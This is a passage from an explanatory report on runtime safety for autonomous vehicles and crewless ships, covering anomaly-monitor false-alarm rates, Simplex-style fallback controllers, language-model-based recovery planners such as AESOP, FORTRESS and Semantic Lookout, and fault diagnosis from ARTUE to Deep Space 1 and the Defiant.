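| Elhafsi and colleagues | Simulated driving | 92% | 22% | One check every 0.5 seconds |
| Brusnicki and colleagues, small trained model | 1,020 real photographs | 91% | About 3% | 0.08 seconds |
| Runwal and colleagues, uncompressed model | Practice video for the UK driving test | 77% | 47% | 0.5 seconds, after a 5-second window |
| Adejumo and colleagues | 235 generated clips | 77% | 12% | About 47 seconds |

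These percentages don't rank the monitors, because each test used different scenes and a different definition of an anomaly.

### Why most alarms could be false

Even a very low false-alarm rate can produce many false alarms, because a monitor makes so many checks. At one check a second, it makes 3,600 an hour. If 0.1% of them raise a false alarm, that is:

3,600 × 0.001 = 3.6 false alarms an hour

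Suppose a real anomaly occurs on average once every 100 hours and the monitor catches 95% of them. In 100 hours, the monitor will raise 360 false alarms and an average of 0.95 correct ones, so about one alarm in 380 is real.

A supervisor who received these alarms would soon learn to ignore them. If the vehicle stopped automatically at each alarm, it would stop every 17 minutes for no reason. If the alarms went to remote staff instead, a fleet of 3,000 taxis would send about 180 false requests a minute. If each request took a minute, Waymo's 70 agents could answer fewer than half.

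The monitors in the table have false-alarm rates much higher than 0.1%. If a monitor checked once a second, a 3% rate would mean more than 100 false alarms an hour. Brusnicki and colleagues report that 97% of their small model's alarms were correct, but half of their test photographs were anomalous. On an ordinary drive, where almost every image is normal, most of its alarms would be false.

The calculation changes if the false flags come in groups. Successive images are nearly identical, so glare or a strange billboard may cause ten false flags in a row. If the monitor treats each run of ten as one alarm, 360 false flags become 36 false alarms, and about one alarm in 39 is real.

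Designers can also require several flags in a row before the monitor acts, as Runwal and colleagues recommend for their system. If the errors were independent, the chance of three false flags in a row would be 0.001³, or one in a billion, and false alarms would almost disappear. But if each false flag has a 90% chance of being followed by another, 81% of the runs of false flags will last for at least three checks, and requiring three flags removes only 7 of the 36 false alarms.

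| Rule | False alarms in 100 hours | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| Count every flag | 360 | 1 in 380 |
| Count each group of about ten flags once | 36 | 1 in 39 |
| Require three flags in a row, with errors in groups | 29 | 1 in 32 |
| Require three flags in a row, with independent errors | 0.0004 | Nearly all |

The table assumes that the monitor still catches 95% of real anomalies under every rule, and it counts each anomaly once. In practice, waiting for three flags adds two seconds and misses anything that appears only briefly. Repeated images may help if spray on the lens hides a small boat in one of them, but a monitor that doesn't recognise a burning boat as a danger may miss it in every image.

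The acceptable number of false alarms depends on what the vehicle does in response. A monitor that only slows a car slightly can raise more of them than one that stops it on a motorway. A slower model could also check each of the monitor's flags before the vehicle acts, as in AESOP, a two-stage system that Loukas, Bassir and colleagues (2025) describe in *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Vehicles*. This helps only if the slower model doesn't make the same mistakes as the monitor.

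### Can a benchmark contain the unforeseen?

Someone has to choose the anomalies in a test, so a critic can object that none of them is truly unforeseen. The UK driving test, for example, uses hazards that examiners expect learner drivers to recognise. Elhafsi and colleagues built their scenes around failures that Tesla drivers had already reported.

Loukas and colleagues used 12 real scenes that had confused automated cars, including a horse-drawn wagon and a traffic officer directing vehicles by hand. But they had given the object detector a list of phrases describing those scenes, such as "maintenance truck carrying portable traffic lights", which a vehicle would not have for something new. The test included no normal scenes, so a program that labeled every scene an anomaly would have been right every time.

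Supporters of semantic monitors can reply that the person who writes a test may foresee a problem that the monitor's designer did not. A language model has learned about trucks, fires, floods and parades from a huge range of text and images, so it may recognise a danger that the vehicle's designers never considered. By that standard, the traffic lights on a truck were unforeseen by the car's designers, even though a researcher later put them in a test.

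This reply is plausible, and Adejumo and colleagues provide some evidence for it. They gave a model extra training on some of their clips and tested it on others. It was 94% accurate on new versions of scenarios from this training, but only about 73% accurate on other scenarios. Without the extra training, the model was 82% accurate. Broad training therefore seems to have transferred better to new scenarios than narrow training did.

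But the researchers had also tried more than 30 wordings of part of the prompt on the same clips and kept the best-performing one, which may have raised the original model's score. Another weakness of relying on broad training as a defence is that the best-known incidents are widely discussed online, so a model may recognise traffic lights on a truck because its training data described that exact mistake.

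A stronger test would use incidents that happened after the developers had finished both the model and its prompt, so that they could not have adjusted the monitor to suit those incidents. It would mix them with long recordings of ordinary travel to give a realistic false-alarm rate. If real anomalies come once in 100 hours, a test with 30 of them would need about 3,000 hours of recordings. Even this test would not cover every future event.

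### Unusual scenes and dangerous ones

A monitor that detects something unusual still has to determine whether it matters. Many strange things are harmless, and many dangers look ordinary.

| | Harmless | Dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | A parked car | A motorboat heading straight for an uncrewed boat |
| Unusual | A picture of a stop sign on a billboard | A fire hose full of water across the road |

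An out-of-distribution score mainly separates familiar-looking objects from unusual ones, but a vehicle needs to separate hazards from harmless objects. It should slow for a motorboat that looks completely normal and drive past a billboard that looks unusual.

Whether a scene is dangerous also depends on what the vehicle does. In an example from Adejumo and colleagues, a car creates a danger by braking hard for the billboard. Driving on is the mistake in the case of the fire hose. Their monitor could therefore label the same scene normal or anomalous, depending on how the car moves.

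It was much better at detecting needless reactions than missed hazards. In the version of the test with a detailed breakdown, it caught 65 of 70 cases in which the car reacted to something harmless, but only 19 of 40 in which the car ignored a hazard. This weakness is serious because a missed hazard can kill someone. The test used a small number of cases and only artificial clips, so results with real cars might differ.

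Elhafsi and colleagues found a related problem in tests with a simulated robot arm that put coloured blocks into bowls. They sometimes added an object that resembled a block or bowl, such as a spatula with a square purple head. The language model flagged 86% of these objects and only 16% of objects that looked clearly different. The model was much less useful for predicting whether the robot would fail, because the robot failed about 30% of the time even with no extra object.

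The language model had information about what might confuse a person, but none about the robot's weaknesses. A monitor on a ship would have the same problem unless its designers gave it information about what the ship's software can and cannot do. To respond to the burning boat beside the channel, the monitor would need to recognise the fire, infer that people might be in the water, and work out that the ship's planned course doesn't account for them. Giving the image a high score for being unusual would complete only part of the first step.

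## Trials of automatic fallback manoeuvres

When a monitor raises an alarm, the vehicle has to act on its own until a person can help. On a ship, help may take minutes to arrive, or longer if the operator is busy with another ship. The simplest fallback is to stop. Christensen and colleagues note that one earlier robot design relied on the robot freezing in place until a person took over. A ship can't always stop, and stopping can put it in more danger.

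### Where stopping is unsafe

A car that stops on a level crossing may be hit by a train. A train travelling at 100 kilometres per hour and braking at 0.7 metres per second squared needs about 550 metres to stop. If its driver sees the car from 300 metres away and brakes at once, the train will still hit the car at almost 70 kilometres per hour. The car should therefore wait before the crossing until there is room for it on the far side. If something goes wrong when the car is already on the tracks, the safest fallback is usually to keep moving until it is off them.

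The main danger of stopping in a live motorway lane is being hit from behind. A driver approaching at 110 kilometres per hour, who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared, needs about 112 metres to stop. That driver can stop in time on a straight road in daylight, but not if the stopped car is hidden until the driver rounds a bend 80 metres before it. The shoulder is safer, but the car may have to cross another lane to reach it. If the fault has disabled the side-facing sensors, changing lanes could be more dangerous than stopping in lane.

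A ship in a narrow channel loses steering as it slows down, because its rudder works by deflecting the water that flows past it. Wind or current can then turn the ship across the channel. A 200-metre ship in a channel 150 metres wide may run aground at both ends and block the way for ships behind it, which also need a long distance to stop.

Near a shore, a stopped ship may have only a limited time before it grounds:

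time left = distance to shallow water / drift speed

A ship that drifts at 2 knots towards rocks one nautical mile away will reach them in 30 minutes. An anchor may hold it if the water is shallow enough and the seabed is suitable, and thrusters may hold it if they still have power. Otherwise, the remote operator needs to get a tug there before the ship reaches the rocks.

### Taking over while there is still room

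A fallback also has to start early enough to work, and **runtime assurance** is a way of designing the vehicle so that it does. Its best-known form, the Simplex architecture, goes back to the 1990s, according to *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017).

In a Simplex design, a complex controller drives the vehicle in normal conditions. It may use machine learning and does not have to be proven safe. When the vehicle gets too close to a safety limit, a monitor switches to a much simpler backup controller that engineers have verified. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, a system that prevents aircraft from flying into the ground. Its backup is a fixed manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls it up.

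The monitor has to switch to the backup while the vehicle is still in a recoverable state. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines a state as recoverable if the backup can keep the vehicle within its safety limits from then on. A car travelling at 100 kilometres per hour towards a wall 10 metres away is no longer in a recoverable state, even though it hasn't hit anything yet.

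If the backup for a car is to brake in a straight line, the car is recoverable as long as:

clear distance > v·t + v²/(2a)

The car's speed is v, the delay before the brakes start working is t, and the deceleration is a. The car covers v·t during the delay. Braking then takes v/a seconds at an average speed of v/2, so the car travels a further v²/(2a).

A car that brakes after a delay of half a second and slows at 7 metres per second squared needs 21 metres to stop from 50 kilometres per hour and 69 metres from 100. On a wet road where it can slow at only 4 metres per second squared, it needs 110 metres to stop from 100 kilometres per hour.

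The monitor also needs a margin for the time between its checks. If it checks ten times a second, a car at 100 kilometres per hour moves 2.8 metres between checks, so on the dry road the monitor should switch at about 72 metres instead of 69. It needs a larger margin if the obstacle is moving towards the car.

The same condition limits the car's speed in fog. If the sensors can confirm only 50 metres of clear road, the car must stay below about 83 kilometres per hour on the dry road and 65 on the wet one.

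For a ship, the calculation must include drift, because the water may be moving. A ship travelling at 12 knots that can decelerate at only 0.02 metres per second squared needs about 950 metres and five minutes to stop. In that time, a one-knot current from the side carries it about 160 metres off its line. A calculation that covered only the water straight ahead would leave out a sandbank on the side the ship drifts towards.

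Turning away often takes less room ahead than stopping. The condition for a turn is roughly:

clear water ahead > v·t + A + c·T

A is how far the ship travels ahead while it turns through 90°, c is the speed of any current towards the danger, and T is the total time. If a 200-metre ship at 12 knots takes 10 seconds to respond and travels 700 metres ahead during a turn of two and a half minutes, it needs about 840 metres with a one-knot current behind it. It also needs deep water on the side it turns towards and, because its stern swings outwards, on the other side too.

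A stopped ship can drift, so its backup controller also has to hold position, reach an anchorage or keep steering. If the engines fail, the ship may be recoverable only where it can anchor.

Simplex designs can also switch to the backup controller when the complex controller would have coped. This happens often if engineers can prove safety only for a small set of states. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer, 2026) describes a design that calculates the safe region for current conditions while the robot is running and chooses among several backup controllers. The design kept a path-following system safe despite deliberately introduced faults, and also protected one whose main controller had learned by imitation.

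Another approach is to check the backup during the journey instead of proving it safe beforehand. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) proves that such checks can be enough to keep a system safe. In one of its case studies, groups of F-16 aircraft controlled by neural networks avoided collisions even though the networks occasionally gave unsafe commands. This matters for ships because a backup that must steer around land and traffic is much harder to verify in advance than one that only brakes.

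Fallback manoeuvres don't help if the monitor fails to detect a pedestrian. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) extends the Simplex idea to perception, where a backup that works differently from the main detector is less likely to share its faults.

The distance condition also treats a burning boat like any other obstacle. A ship's software would have to interpret the scene to choose a suitable fallback.

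### Keeping several escape routes open

Foundation models, such as large language models and vision-language models, can interpret a wide range of scenes, but they may take many seconds to respond. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) describes AESOP, which is designed to keep a robot safe during that delay.

AESOP uses a fast detector to compare the current scene with records of normal trips. If the scene is unusual, the detector sends a description of it to a larger language model. That model determines whether the anomaly is dangerous and, if so, which of several prepared recoveries to use. For a delivery drone, the choices might be to land in a car park or in a field.

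The drone could fly too far to reach the field before the language model answers. AESOP's planner prevents this by calculating a path to each landing site and requiring all the paths to be identical for the first K seconds, where K is the longest the model should take to answer. The drone can therefore still reach every site when the answer comes. In practice, the drone usually slows down.

The same idea could work for a small ferry approaching a fork in a channel, with an anchorage on the left and a wide basin on the right. If the fork is 300 metres ahead and the model's answer could take two minutes, the ferry must stay below 2.5 metres per second, or about 5 knots. At a higher speed, it might have to commit to one side before the answer arrives.

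Sinha and colleagues compared three planners in 500 simulated drone flights. They counted how often the drone reached the landing site the language model had chosen.

| Planner | Reached the chosen site |
|---|---|
| AESOP | 100% |
| Keeps a fallback ready but ignores the model's delay | 23% |
| Starts planning a recovery only after detecting danger | 15% |

These results show the value of planning for the delay, but they don't show that the model chose the right site. In a separate test with written descriptions of scenes from an air taxi, GPT-4 classified 89% of the dangerous anomalies and 10% of the harmless ones as needing a fallback. A small version of Llama 2 was right 52% of the time, about as often as random guessing would be.

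The delay can also be longer than the planner allows for. Sinha and colleagues assumed in simulation that the model would answer within 1.5 seconds, but when they timed online queries from the drone's computer, GPT-3.5 took 3.1 seconds on average and GPT-4 took almost 19. They could raise K, the delay the planner allows for, but the robot would have to keep all its fallback options available for longer. A lost connection can also delay an answer indefinitely, and they did not specify what the robot should do if no answer arrives in time.

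AESOP also ran on a real drone, which diverted when another drone was sitting on its landing spot and carried on when the unusual object was a keyboard on the ground. The trial is encouraging evidence that the parts work together, but it covered only a few situations.

### Finding a safe place in advance

AESOP chooses from safe places that its designers have already defined. These may be unsafe when the vehicle needs them, for example if a field is full of people or a car park is on fire. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) presents FORTRESS, a system that looks for safe places during the journey.

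Engineers give FORTRESS general descriptions of safe places, such as "empty flat roofs" for a drone or "vacant road shoulders" for a car. A vision-language model marks matching places in the camera image, and the software stores their positions. Another model lists ways the trip could go wrong, such as "near human" or "high temperature". These steps take several seconds, but the delay matters little because they happen before any alarm.

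When a monitor raises an alarm, the software plans a path to one of the stored places. It compares descriptions of what is near each point on the path with the list of dangers. It treats a point as unsafe if its description is more similar to a listed danger than nearly all the descriptions from earlier safe trips were. This method can distinguish a ladder from a person on a ladder, even if the robot has never had an accident with either.

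The planner looks for the path whose most dangerous point is as safe as possible. Average safety would be misleading, because a path with nine safe points and one in the middle of a fire could still have a good average. If no path to the first destination is safe, the planner tries another destination.

On the drone's computer, planning took about 1.3 seconds on average and each check for danger took about a hundredth of a second. A car at 50 kilometres per hour travels 18 metres in 1.3 seconds. Finding possible landing places took 5.8 seconds and listing the dangers took 3.7 to 15.7 seconds, depending on the model, so doing both in advance saved a lot of time.

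FORTRESS also did well at classifying written descriptions of scenes as safe or unsafe. For boats, its best version had a balanced accuracy of 97%, compared with 83% for the best of three reasoning models that judged each scene directly. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of dangerous scenes flagged and the share of safe scenes correctly classified as safe. The two scores were 90% and 86% for cars, and 90% and 87% for scenes from a real walking robot.

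However, FORTRESS needed a different embedding model for its best result in each of these tests. The model that scored 97% on boats scored only 73% on the walking robot, and the one that scored 90% on the robot scored 72% on boats. Somebody installing FORTRESS on a new vehicle would not know in advance which model to use. The boat test also used only text, so it did not measure how well FORTRESS would interpret a camera image at sea.

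Ganai and colleagues argue that although dangerous scenes vary endlessly, most belong to a limited number of general types. Their results generally improved when they asked language models to list more types of danger, up to 50. The system could still miss an event that resembles nothing on the list.

Stored places can also go out of date. A car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour is more than 400 metres past an empty shoulder that its camera saw 30 seconds ago, and a broken-down lorry may have pulled into the next shoulder since the camera saw it. FORTRESS treats its safe places and hazards as fixed, and Ganai and colleagues list moving goals, such as a gap in traffic, as future work.

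### How Semantic Lookout chooses a path

Christensen and colleagues designed Semantic Lookout for the time between an alert and a remote operator taking control of a boat. They wanted it to fit the draft IMO code, so it makes one short move, notifies the operator and leaves the voyage plan unchanged.

Semantic Lookout uses a single image from a camera at the front of the boat. Software first labels each part of the image as water or something else. It then draws straight paths ahead of the boat and discards any that pass within 40 pixels of something that isn't water. It keeps up to 15 of the remaining paths, well spread out, and numbers them on the image. The number 0 means holding position.

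A vision-language model receives the numbered image and returns one number. It also describes, in at most 15 words each, what is in the scene, why it matters and what the boat should do. If the model doesn't answer in time or returns an invalid reply, or if there is no clear path, the boat holds position and alerts the operator.

The boat then follows the chosen path at 1 knot. When the alert occurs, the software fixes the paths to positions on the water, so they don't shift if the boat moves while the model is working. The system chooses a path only once.

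The operator can intervene with a joystick at any time. The software combines the two sets of commands:

thrust = (1 − α) × software's command + (0.5 + 0.5α) × operator's command

While the operator is using the joystick, α rises steadily from 0 to 1. The operator's input affects the boat immediately, but at first it has half the weight of the software's. If the two push equally hard in opposite directions, they cancel out a third of the way through the transition, and the boat starts to follow the operator only after that. The gradual change lets the software resume control smoothly if the connection drops. But a slow transition could waste time in an emergency, so a larger vessel might also need a button that cuts the software off at once.

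### Forty harbour scenes

The main test used 40 scenes from a harbour in Norway, ten for each of four hazards: a flag warning of divers, a person in the water, a fire, and a sign such as "keep out". The flags and people were real, but the researchers added the fires and signs with an AI image editor because real ones would have been dangerous or impractical.

At least 11 people looked at each image and marked the paths they found acceptable. A path counted as acceptable if at least 60% of them marked it. The researchers then tested 21 models and settings, running each one three times per scene and taking the majority choice. They compared the results with simple rules based only on geometry, such as always taking the path furthest to the right.

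GPT-5 with a low reasoning setting did best, and took about 16 seconds per answer.

| Acceptable choices | GPT-5, low reasoning | Always hold position | Always take the path furthest right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire (10 scenes) | 8 | 6 | 5 |
| Diver flag (10) | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| Person in the water (10) | 5 | 4 | 7 |
| Sign (10) | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| All 40 | 27 | 18 | 20 |

Each simple rule failed badly on one kind of scene, while GPT-5 was right at least half the time on all four kinds. GPT-5 also chose one of the paths people liked best in 48% of scenes, compared with 38% for holding position and 13% for turning right. This supports the idea that interpreting the scene helps.

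But the advantage is uncertain. With only 40 scenes, the 95% confidence interval for GPT-5's overall score runs from 52% to 80% and overlaps the intervals for both rules. Reporting the best of 21 versions also favours the winner, since one of them was likely to do well partly by luck. Only six of the 21 beat the rule of always turning right, and eight did no better than always holding position. Testing the winning version on new scenes would be fairer.

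The models described the scenes better than they chose paths. A version of GPT-5 graded their descriptions from 0 to 1, with half the score for identifying the hazard and the rest for explaining why it mattered and suggesting a safe response. GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting scored 0.87 but took 59 seconds. GPT-4.1 scored 0.83 in less than 6 seconds, but the paths it chose were acceptable no more often than holding position. Using GPT-5 as the grader might have biased the scores towards answers like its own, although the descriptions were graded without the models' names.

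The models had the most trouble identifying diver flags and people in the water. These appeared small in the image, and the models often misclassified them as buoys or clutter. Even then, a model might recommend slowing down and keeping clear, which is sensible near almost any object. An operator could wrongly conclude from this advice that the model had recognised the danger.

The test assumed that the boat started from rest, but response speed matters more when a ship is moving. A ship at 12 knots covers about 100 metres in 16 seconds. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning answered in about 7 seconds and made acceptable choices in 60% of scenes, so Christensen and colleagues recommend running a fast model repeatedly and a slower one when there is time.

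### Fires and the field run

For the ten fire scenes, the researchers also calculated how far each choice would take the boat from the fire. They simulated 60 seconds of travel at 1 knot, enough to cover about 31 metres.

| Choice | Average change in distance from the fire after 60 seconds |
|---|---|
| Semantic Lookout | 3.5 metres further away |
| Hold position | No change |
| Path furthest right | 2.9 metres closer |
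| Straight ahead | 4.3 metres closer |

The average for Semantic Lookout depends heavily on one scene, in which the boat moved 19.5 metres away. In the other nine it gained about 1.7 metres on average, and in the worst case it ended up 0.9 metres closer. These are small distances if fuel might explode. They are small partly because all the paths lead forward, so the boat can't back away from a fire ahead. The simulation assumed that the fire stayed still, but a burning boat can drift.

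The researchers then tested the whole sequence in the harbour with a 5-metre research boat. In each of five runs, they attached a diver flag to a buoy and raised the alert by hand. The software chose a path, the boat began to follow it, and a person at the remote workstation took over and brought it to a dock. In one run, the model identified the flag and recommended passing to the left of the buoy at low speed.

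All five people took over safely, although three had never driven a boat. The model took about 30 seconds to respond because the researchers had chosen a slower one that was better at recognising diver flags. The researchers raised the alerts themselves, so the runs are evidence that the fallback and handover can work on a real boat, but not that the boat would have detected the flag without help.

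Several participants weren't sure whether the software was steering or only making a suggestion. This is a serious problem for a fallback. The crew of the Manawanui lost their ship after failing to realise that the autopilot was on. Participants also found the explanations too long to read under pressure. They wanted the hazard and the boat's path drawn directly on the camera view, so they wouldn't have to look back and forth between it and the map.

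One forward-facing camera can't show a safe route behind the boat, and even a better model couldn't choose a route that the camera doesn't show. The researchers didn't test the camera at night or with glare or spray on the lens. They suggest adding radar, lidar or thermal cameras and letting the software plan again as the scene changes. They used models available in 2025. Newer ones may recognise small flags better and respond faster, but the researchers would have to repeat the test to find out.

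### When the diagnosis is wrong

Critics can object that a fallback manoeuvre can be wrong if the software misdiagnoses the problem. In the Cruise crash, pulling over was the wrong response because the software had misclassified the collision. Semantic Lookout could likewise steer too close to a diver if it misclassifies the flag as an ordinary buoy.

Even a verified backup is proven safe only under the conditions assumed in the proof. Suppose a car's monitor is set for braking at 7 metres per second squared, but ice on the road reduces the real figure to 1.5. At 50 kilometres per hour, the monitor allows 21 metres for stopping, but the car needs 71. Hodge and colleagues point out that safety guarantees can't be relied on outside the operational design domain, and that a system can't easily detect when it has left that domain.

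Semantic Lookout arguably limits the harm a wrong diagnosis can do. The boat moves slowly, stays on what appears to be clear water and soon hands over to a person. After 30 seconds at 1 knot, it is about 15 metres from where it started. If it hits something at that speed, it has less than 1% of the energy it would have at 12 knots. An operator who realises the choice was wrong can usually steer back.

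This is a good reply for a small boat in open water, where a few metres in the wrong direction rarely matter, but it is much weaker when someone is very close. The Cruise taxi was moving slowly when it dragged the pedestrian, and a boat's propellers could seriously injure a diver within a few metres. Holding position isn't necessarily safe either, because the boat may have to run its thrusters to stay in place.

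Large ships also can't easily make short, reversible moves. A ship at 12 knots may need several minutes to slow to 1 knot, and it has to choose a safe direction in the meantime. Slowing down early would leave it more options later, much as AESOP's planner does for a robot, but only if there is enough room and the ship can still steer. AESOP offers less protection once the language model has chosen a recovery, because the robot then commits to it.

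Rechecking the scene after each move may catch some mistakes, because a flag that is unreadable from 50 metres may be clear from 30. But if the model misreads the flag every time, a series of short moves can bring the boat just as close to the diver as one long move.

Researchers could test how much protection short moves provide by deliberately giving the software wrong diagnoses. For example, they could label a diver flag as a buoy, or hide a person in the water from the model, and then measure how close the boat gets before an operator intervenes. They should run the same scenes with a boat that slows down and keeps its course, and with one that holds position. If Semantic Lookout causes dangerous approaches no more often than these simpler fallbacks when its diagnosis is wrong, and less often when it is right, that would be good evidence for using it.

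## Attempts to diagnose a fault and continue without a person

A fallback gives more time to respond, but it doesn't remove the fault. A person or software still has to work out what is wrong, then either find another way to finish the trip or abandon it. If nobody is aboard and the connection is poor, software has to do this alone. Much of the research concerns spacecraft and underwater vehicles, because people often can't reach either in time to help.

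### Choosing a new goal

Most planning software pursues the goal a person gave it. If a storm blocks the way to a port, the software looks for another route to the same port. *Goal-Driven Autonomy in a Navy Strategy Simulation* (Molineaux, Klenk and Aha, 2010) presents ARTUE (Autonomous Response to Unexpected Events), a program that can also change the goal.

A follow-up by Powell, Molineaux and Aha (2011), in *Active and Interactive Discovery of Goal Selection Knowledge*, sets out the method in four steps:

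1. Compare what the plan predicted with what the sensors report, and look for a discrepancy.
2. Find an explanation that would account for it.
3. Form a new goal that fits the explanation.
4. Rank the new goal against the existing ones and choose which to pursue.

Suppose a cargo ship's plan assumes calm weather, but its sensors detect signs of a storm. The program infers that a storm is coming, sets a goal of getting the ship to shelter, and ranks that above delivering the cargo. Once the storm has passed, it can resume the delivery.

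Molineaux and colleagues tested ARTUE in a US Navy simulator that trains officers in anti-submarine warfare. They found that it performed well and that each of its parts contributed. However, ARTUE chooses goals using rules that experts wrote. It can handle an unexpected storm, for example, only because one of those rules covers storms. Powell and colleagues acknowledge that it can't respond to situations the rules don't cover.

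The burning boat beside the channel might not trigger even the first step, because the ship's plan includes no prediction about that boat that the fire could contradict.

Powell and colleagues built a version that learns new rules by asking an expert. When it is unsure, it describes the situation and the expert picks a goal. The program then has to work out which facts mattered to the expert, which is difficult because each stored situation contains 40 to 70 facts and usually no more than five are relevant. After one storm, for example, it might treat a helicopter's position as part of the reason for seeking shelter.

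In two simulated scenarios, the new version reached about 90% of ARTUE's performance after 5 practice trials in one and 15 in the other. Over 30 trials, it asked an average of 11 questions in the iceberg scenario and 27 in the submarine hunt. The "expert" was another program that supplied correct answers. When the researchers stopped it from correcting mistakes after each trial, an early wrong assumption could persist and cause a catastrophic failure. A ship drifting towards rocks has no time for practice trials, so an operator would have to do this teaching beforehand in a simulator, using situations that somebody had foreseen.

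### The metacognitive loop

In *Logic, Self-awareness and Self-improvement* (2005), Anderson and Perlis proposed a design that relies less on knowing the cause of a fault. Their "metacognitive loop" is software that monitors other software. It detects an anomaly, assesses it and guides the response.

In one example, a driverless vehicle in the DARPA Grand Challenge, a US government competition, kept trying to drive through a fence its sensors couldn't detect. Checking whether it was moving forward as expected would have revealed the problem whatever the obstacle was, while a better fence detector would have helped only with fences.

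The loop compares each anomaly with a list of known types, each with its own remedies. If nothing matches, it falls back on a general response: ask for help, use trial and error, put the task on hold, give up or ignore the anomaly. If a remedy brings no progress within a set time, the loop treats that as a new anomaly and tries something else.

Anderson and Perlis tested the idea on a program that learned to collect two rewards in a grid of 64 squares. After 10,000 moves, they abruptly changed the value of the rewards. Ordinary learning programs did worse after bigger changes. A crude version of the loop, which relearned everything after its expectations failed three times, outperformed them after large changes. A more selective version, which could also do nothing or make a small adjustment, did best overall, although it did less well after medium-sized changes.

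They also describe a navigation program that recorded its collisions and used them to retrain itself, and a dialogue program that asked what "Metro" meant when it didn't recognise the word. These results support the general idea, but mistakes in the tests had minor consequences. A wrong move in the grid reduced the reward only slightly, whereas a ship can't learn by colliding with things.

Somebody also has to choose the right expectations. In the grid, the time between rewards was a very useful sign of trouble, but the average reward per move was not. On a ship, "the distance to land should not shrink" might be a good expectation in open water but a useless one when approaching a harbour.

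### An hour from a lee shore

Suppose a crewless cargo ship loses its steering two nautical miles off a shore that the wind is blowing towards. The ship has stopped its engine and is drifting at 2 knots, so it has an hour before it hits the rocks. The nearest tug needs 40 minutes to arrive and another 15 to attach a line. After 45 minutes, the ship will reach water shallow enough for anchoring, half a nautical mile from the rocks.

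| Task | Goal-driven autonomy | Metacognitive loop | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice the problem | The heading did not change as the plan predicted | The same, or simply that the ship is approaching land | A model of how the ship turns and drifts |
| Find the cause | Look for a fault that explains the heading | Look for a matching type of anomaly | A model of the steering gear |
| Choose a response | Form the goal of staying off the rocks | Use a listed remedy, or a general one such as asking for help | Written rules, plus knowledge that may be in no rule |
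| Set priorities | Rank safety above the delivery | Limit the time spent on each attempt | Authority to give up the voyage |
| Carry it out | Send commands to the equipment | Send commands to the equipment | Working equipment, and sometimes hands |

Software can do part of the diagnosis with just a model of the ship. For example, if it orders the rudder 20° to the right, but the rudder's angle sensor stays at zero and the ship doesn't turn, the rudder probably hasn't moved, and the software can start the spare hydraulic pump. If the sensor reads 20° but the ship doesn't turn, even though it's moving fast enough to steer, either the sensor is wrong or part of the rudder is missing, and another pump won't help.

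The order of these steps matters as much as the diagnosis. The tug needs 55 minutes in all, which leaves five to spare. If the software spends ten minutes on the pumps before it calls, the ship will hit the rocks five minutes before the tug has it under control. The software should call the tug at once and cancel it if the steering comes back. The metacognitive loop can do this because asking for help doesn't require a diagnosis. In goal-driven autonomy, the explanation comes before the new goal, so its designers would need to limit how long the software spends on the explanation.

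The software can also gain time by slowing the drift. If a bow thruster and the main engine together cut the drift to 1 knot, the ship has two hours instead of one. To find out whether they can, the software can use a model of the damaged ship, or run them in a short burst and measure the result. Pausing the task, which is harmless for many programs, would use up the hour while the ship kept drifting.

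Other decisions depend on knowledge that people may never have written down. Suppose a power cable crosses the only place where the anchor would hold. The chart prohibits anchoring there, and a designer may have programmed the ship to follow that rule. A captain would probably drop the anchor anyway if the alternative was losing the ship. A nearby fishing boat might be powerful enough to hold the ship's bow into the wind, but the software would have to identify that option and request help. Designers could add a rule for each of these cases, but only if somebody thought of the case first.

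Software can't make physical repairs, such as cutting a rope away from a ship's rudder or replacing a burst hydraulic hose. Even a tug may be no use if nobody is aboard the ship to take its line, so the owner would have to fit towing gear that the tug's crew can pick up without boarding.

### Deep Space 1

The best-known early trial of self-diagnosis was in May 1999, when NASA let a program called Remote Agent control its Deep Space 1 probe. One part of the program planned the probe's activities, another carried out the plan, and a third, Livingstone, diagnosed faults. Livingstone compared sensor readings with predictions from models of the probe's components. If they didn't match, it looked for the failures most likely to explain the difference.

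Engineers simulated three faults in the final part of the trial, and Remote Agent handled all of them. It reactivated an electronics unit that had stopped working, detected that a sensor was giving false readings, and, when a thruster was stuck off, switched to a way of steering that did not need it.

About a day into the trial, however, a fault that nobody had simulated kept Remote Agent from turning off the probe's engine on schedule. Two parts of its software were each waiting for the other because of a timing error that had not appeared in tests on the ground. People on Earth noticed, stopped the trial, and ran a shorter one a few days later to complete the original objectives.

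Livingstone had models of the probe's hardware but not of this error in the software running it. A simple independent timer could have detected that the engine was still on after its scheduled stop. It couldn't have identified the cause, but it could have shut the engine down and put the probe in a safe state.

### The Mayflower's generator

The Mayflower Autonomous Ship, a 15-metre research vessel from IBM and the marine research organisation ProMare, set out from Plymouth, England, in June 2021 to cross the Atlantic with nobody aboard. It turned back after about three days because part of its generator's exhaust had failed.

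The ship left again in April 2022. Generator trouble forced it to divert to the Azores, where people repaired it, and an electrical fault later forced it to divert to Halifax, Nova Scotia. It reached Plymouth, Massachusetts, at the end of June, about two months after leaving England.

These stops are not evidence that the navigation software was poor. The ship reached places where people could repair it, which is a useful kind of recovery. But better diagnosis would not have repaired a broken exhaust. An engineer on board could have attempted some of these repairs at sea, but crewless ships don't carry one.

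### Defiant and redundancy in place of repair

The US military research agency DARPA has tried to design around this problem. Its NOMARS programme (No Manning Required Ship) produced the Defiant, a 180-foot vessel designed never to carry a crew. It has no cabins or galley, which leaves more room for machinery. It also carries duplicate equipment, so if some fails during a long voyage, the ship can continue to port with the rest.

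A simple calculation shows how much redundancy can help. Suppose a ship needs two working generators, and each generator has a 20% chance of failing during the voyage. With only two generators, both must survive:

0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64

With four, the ship loses too much power only if all four fail or only one survives:

1 − (0.2⁴ + 4 × 0.8 × 0.2³) = 0.973

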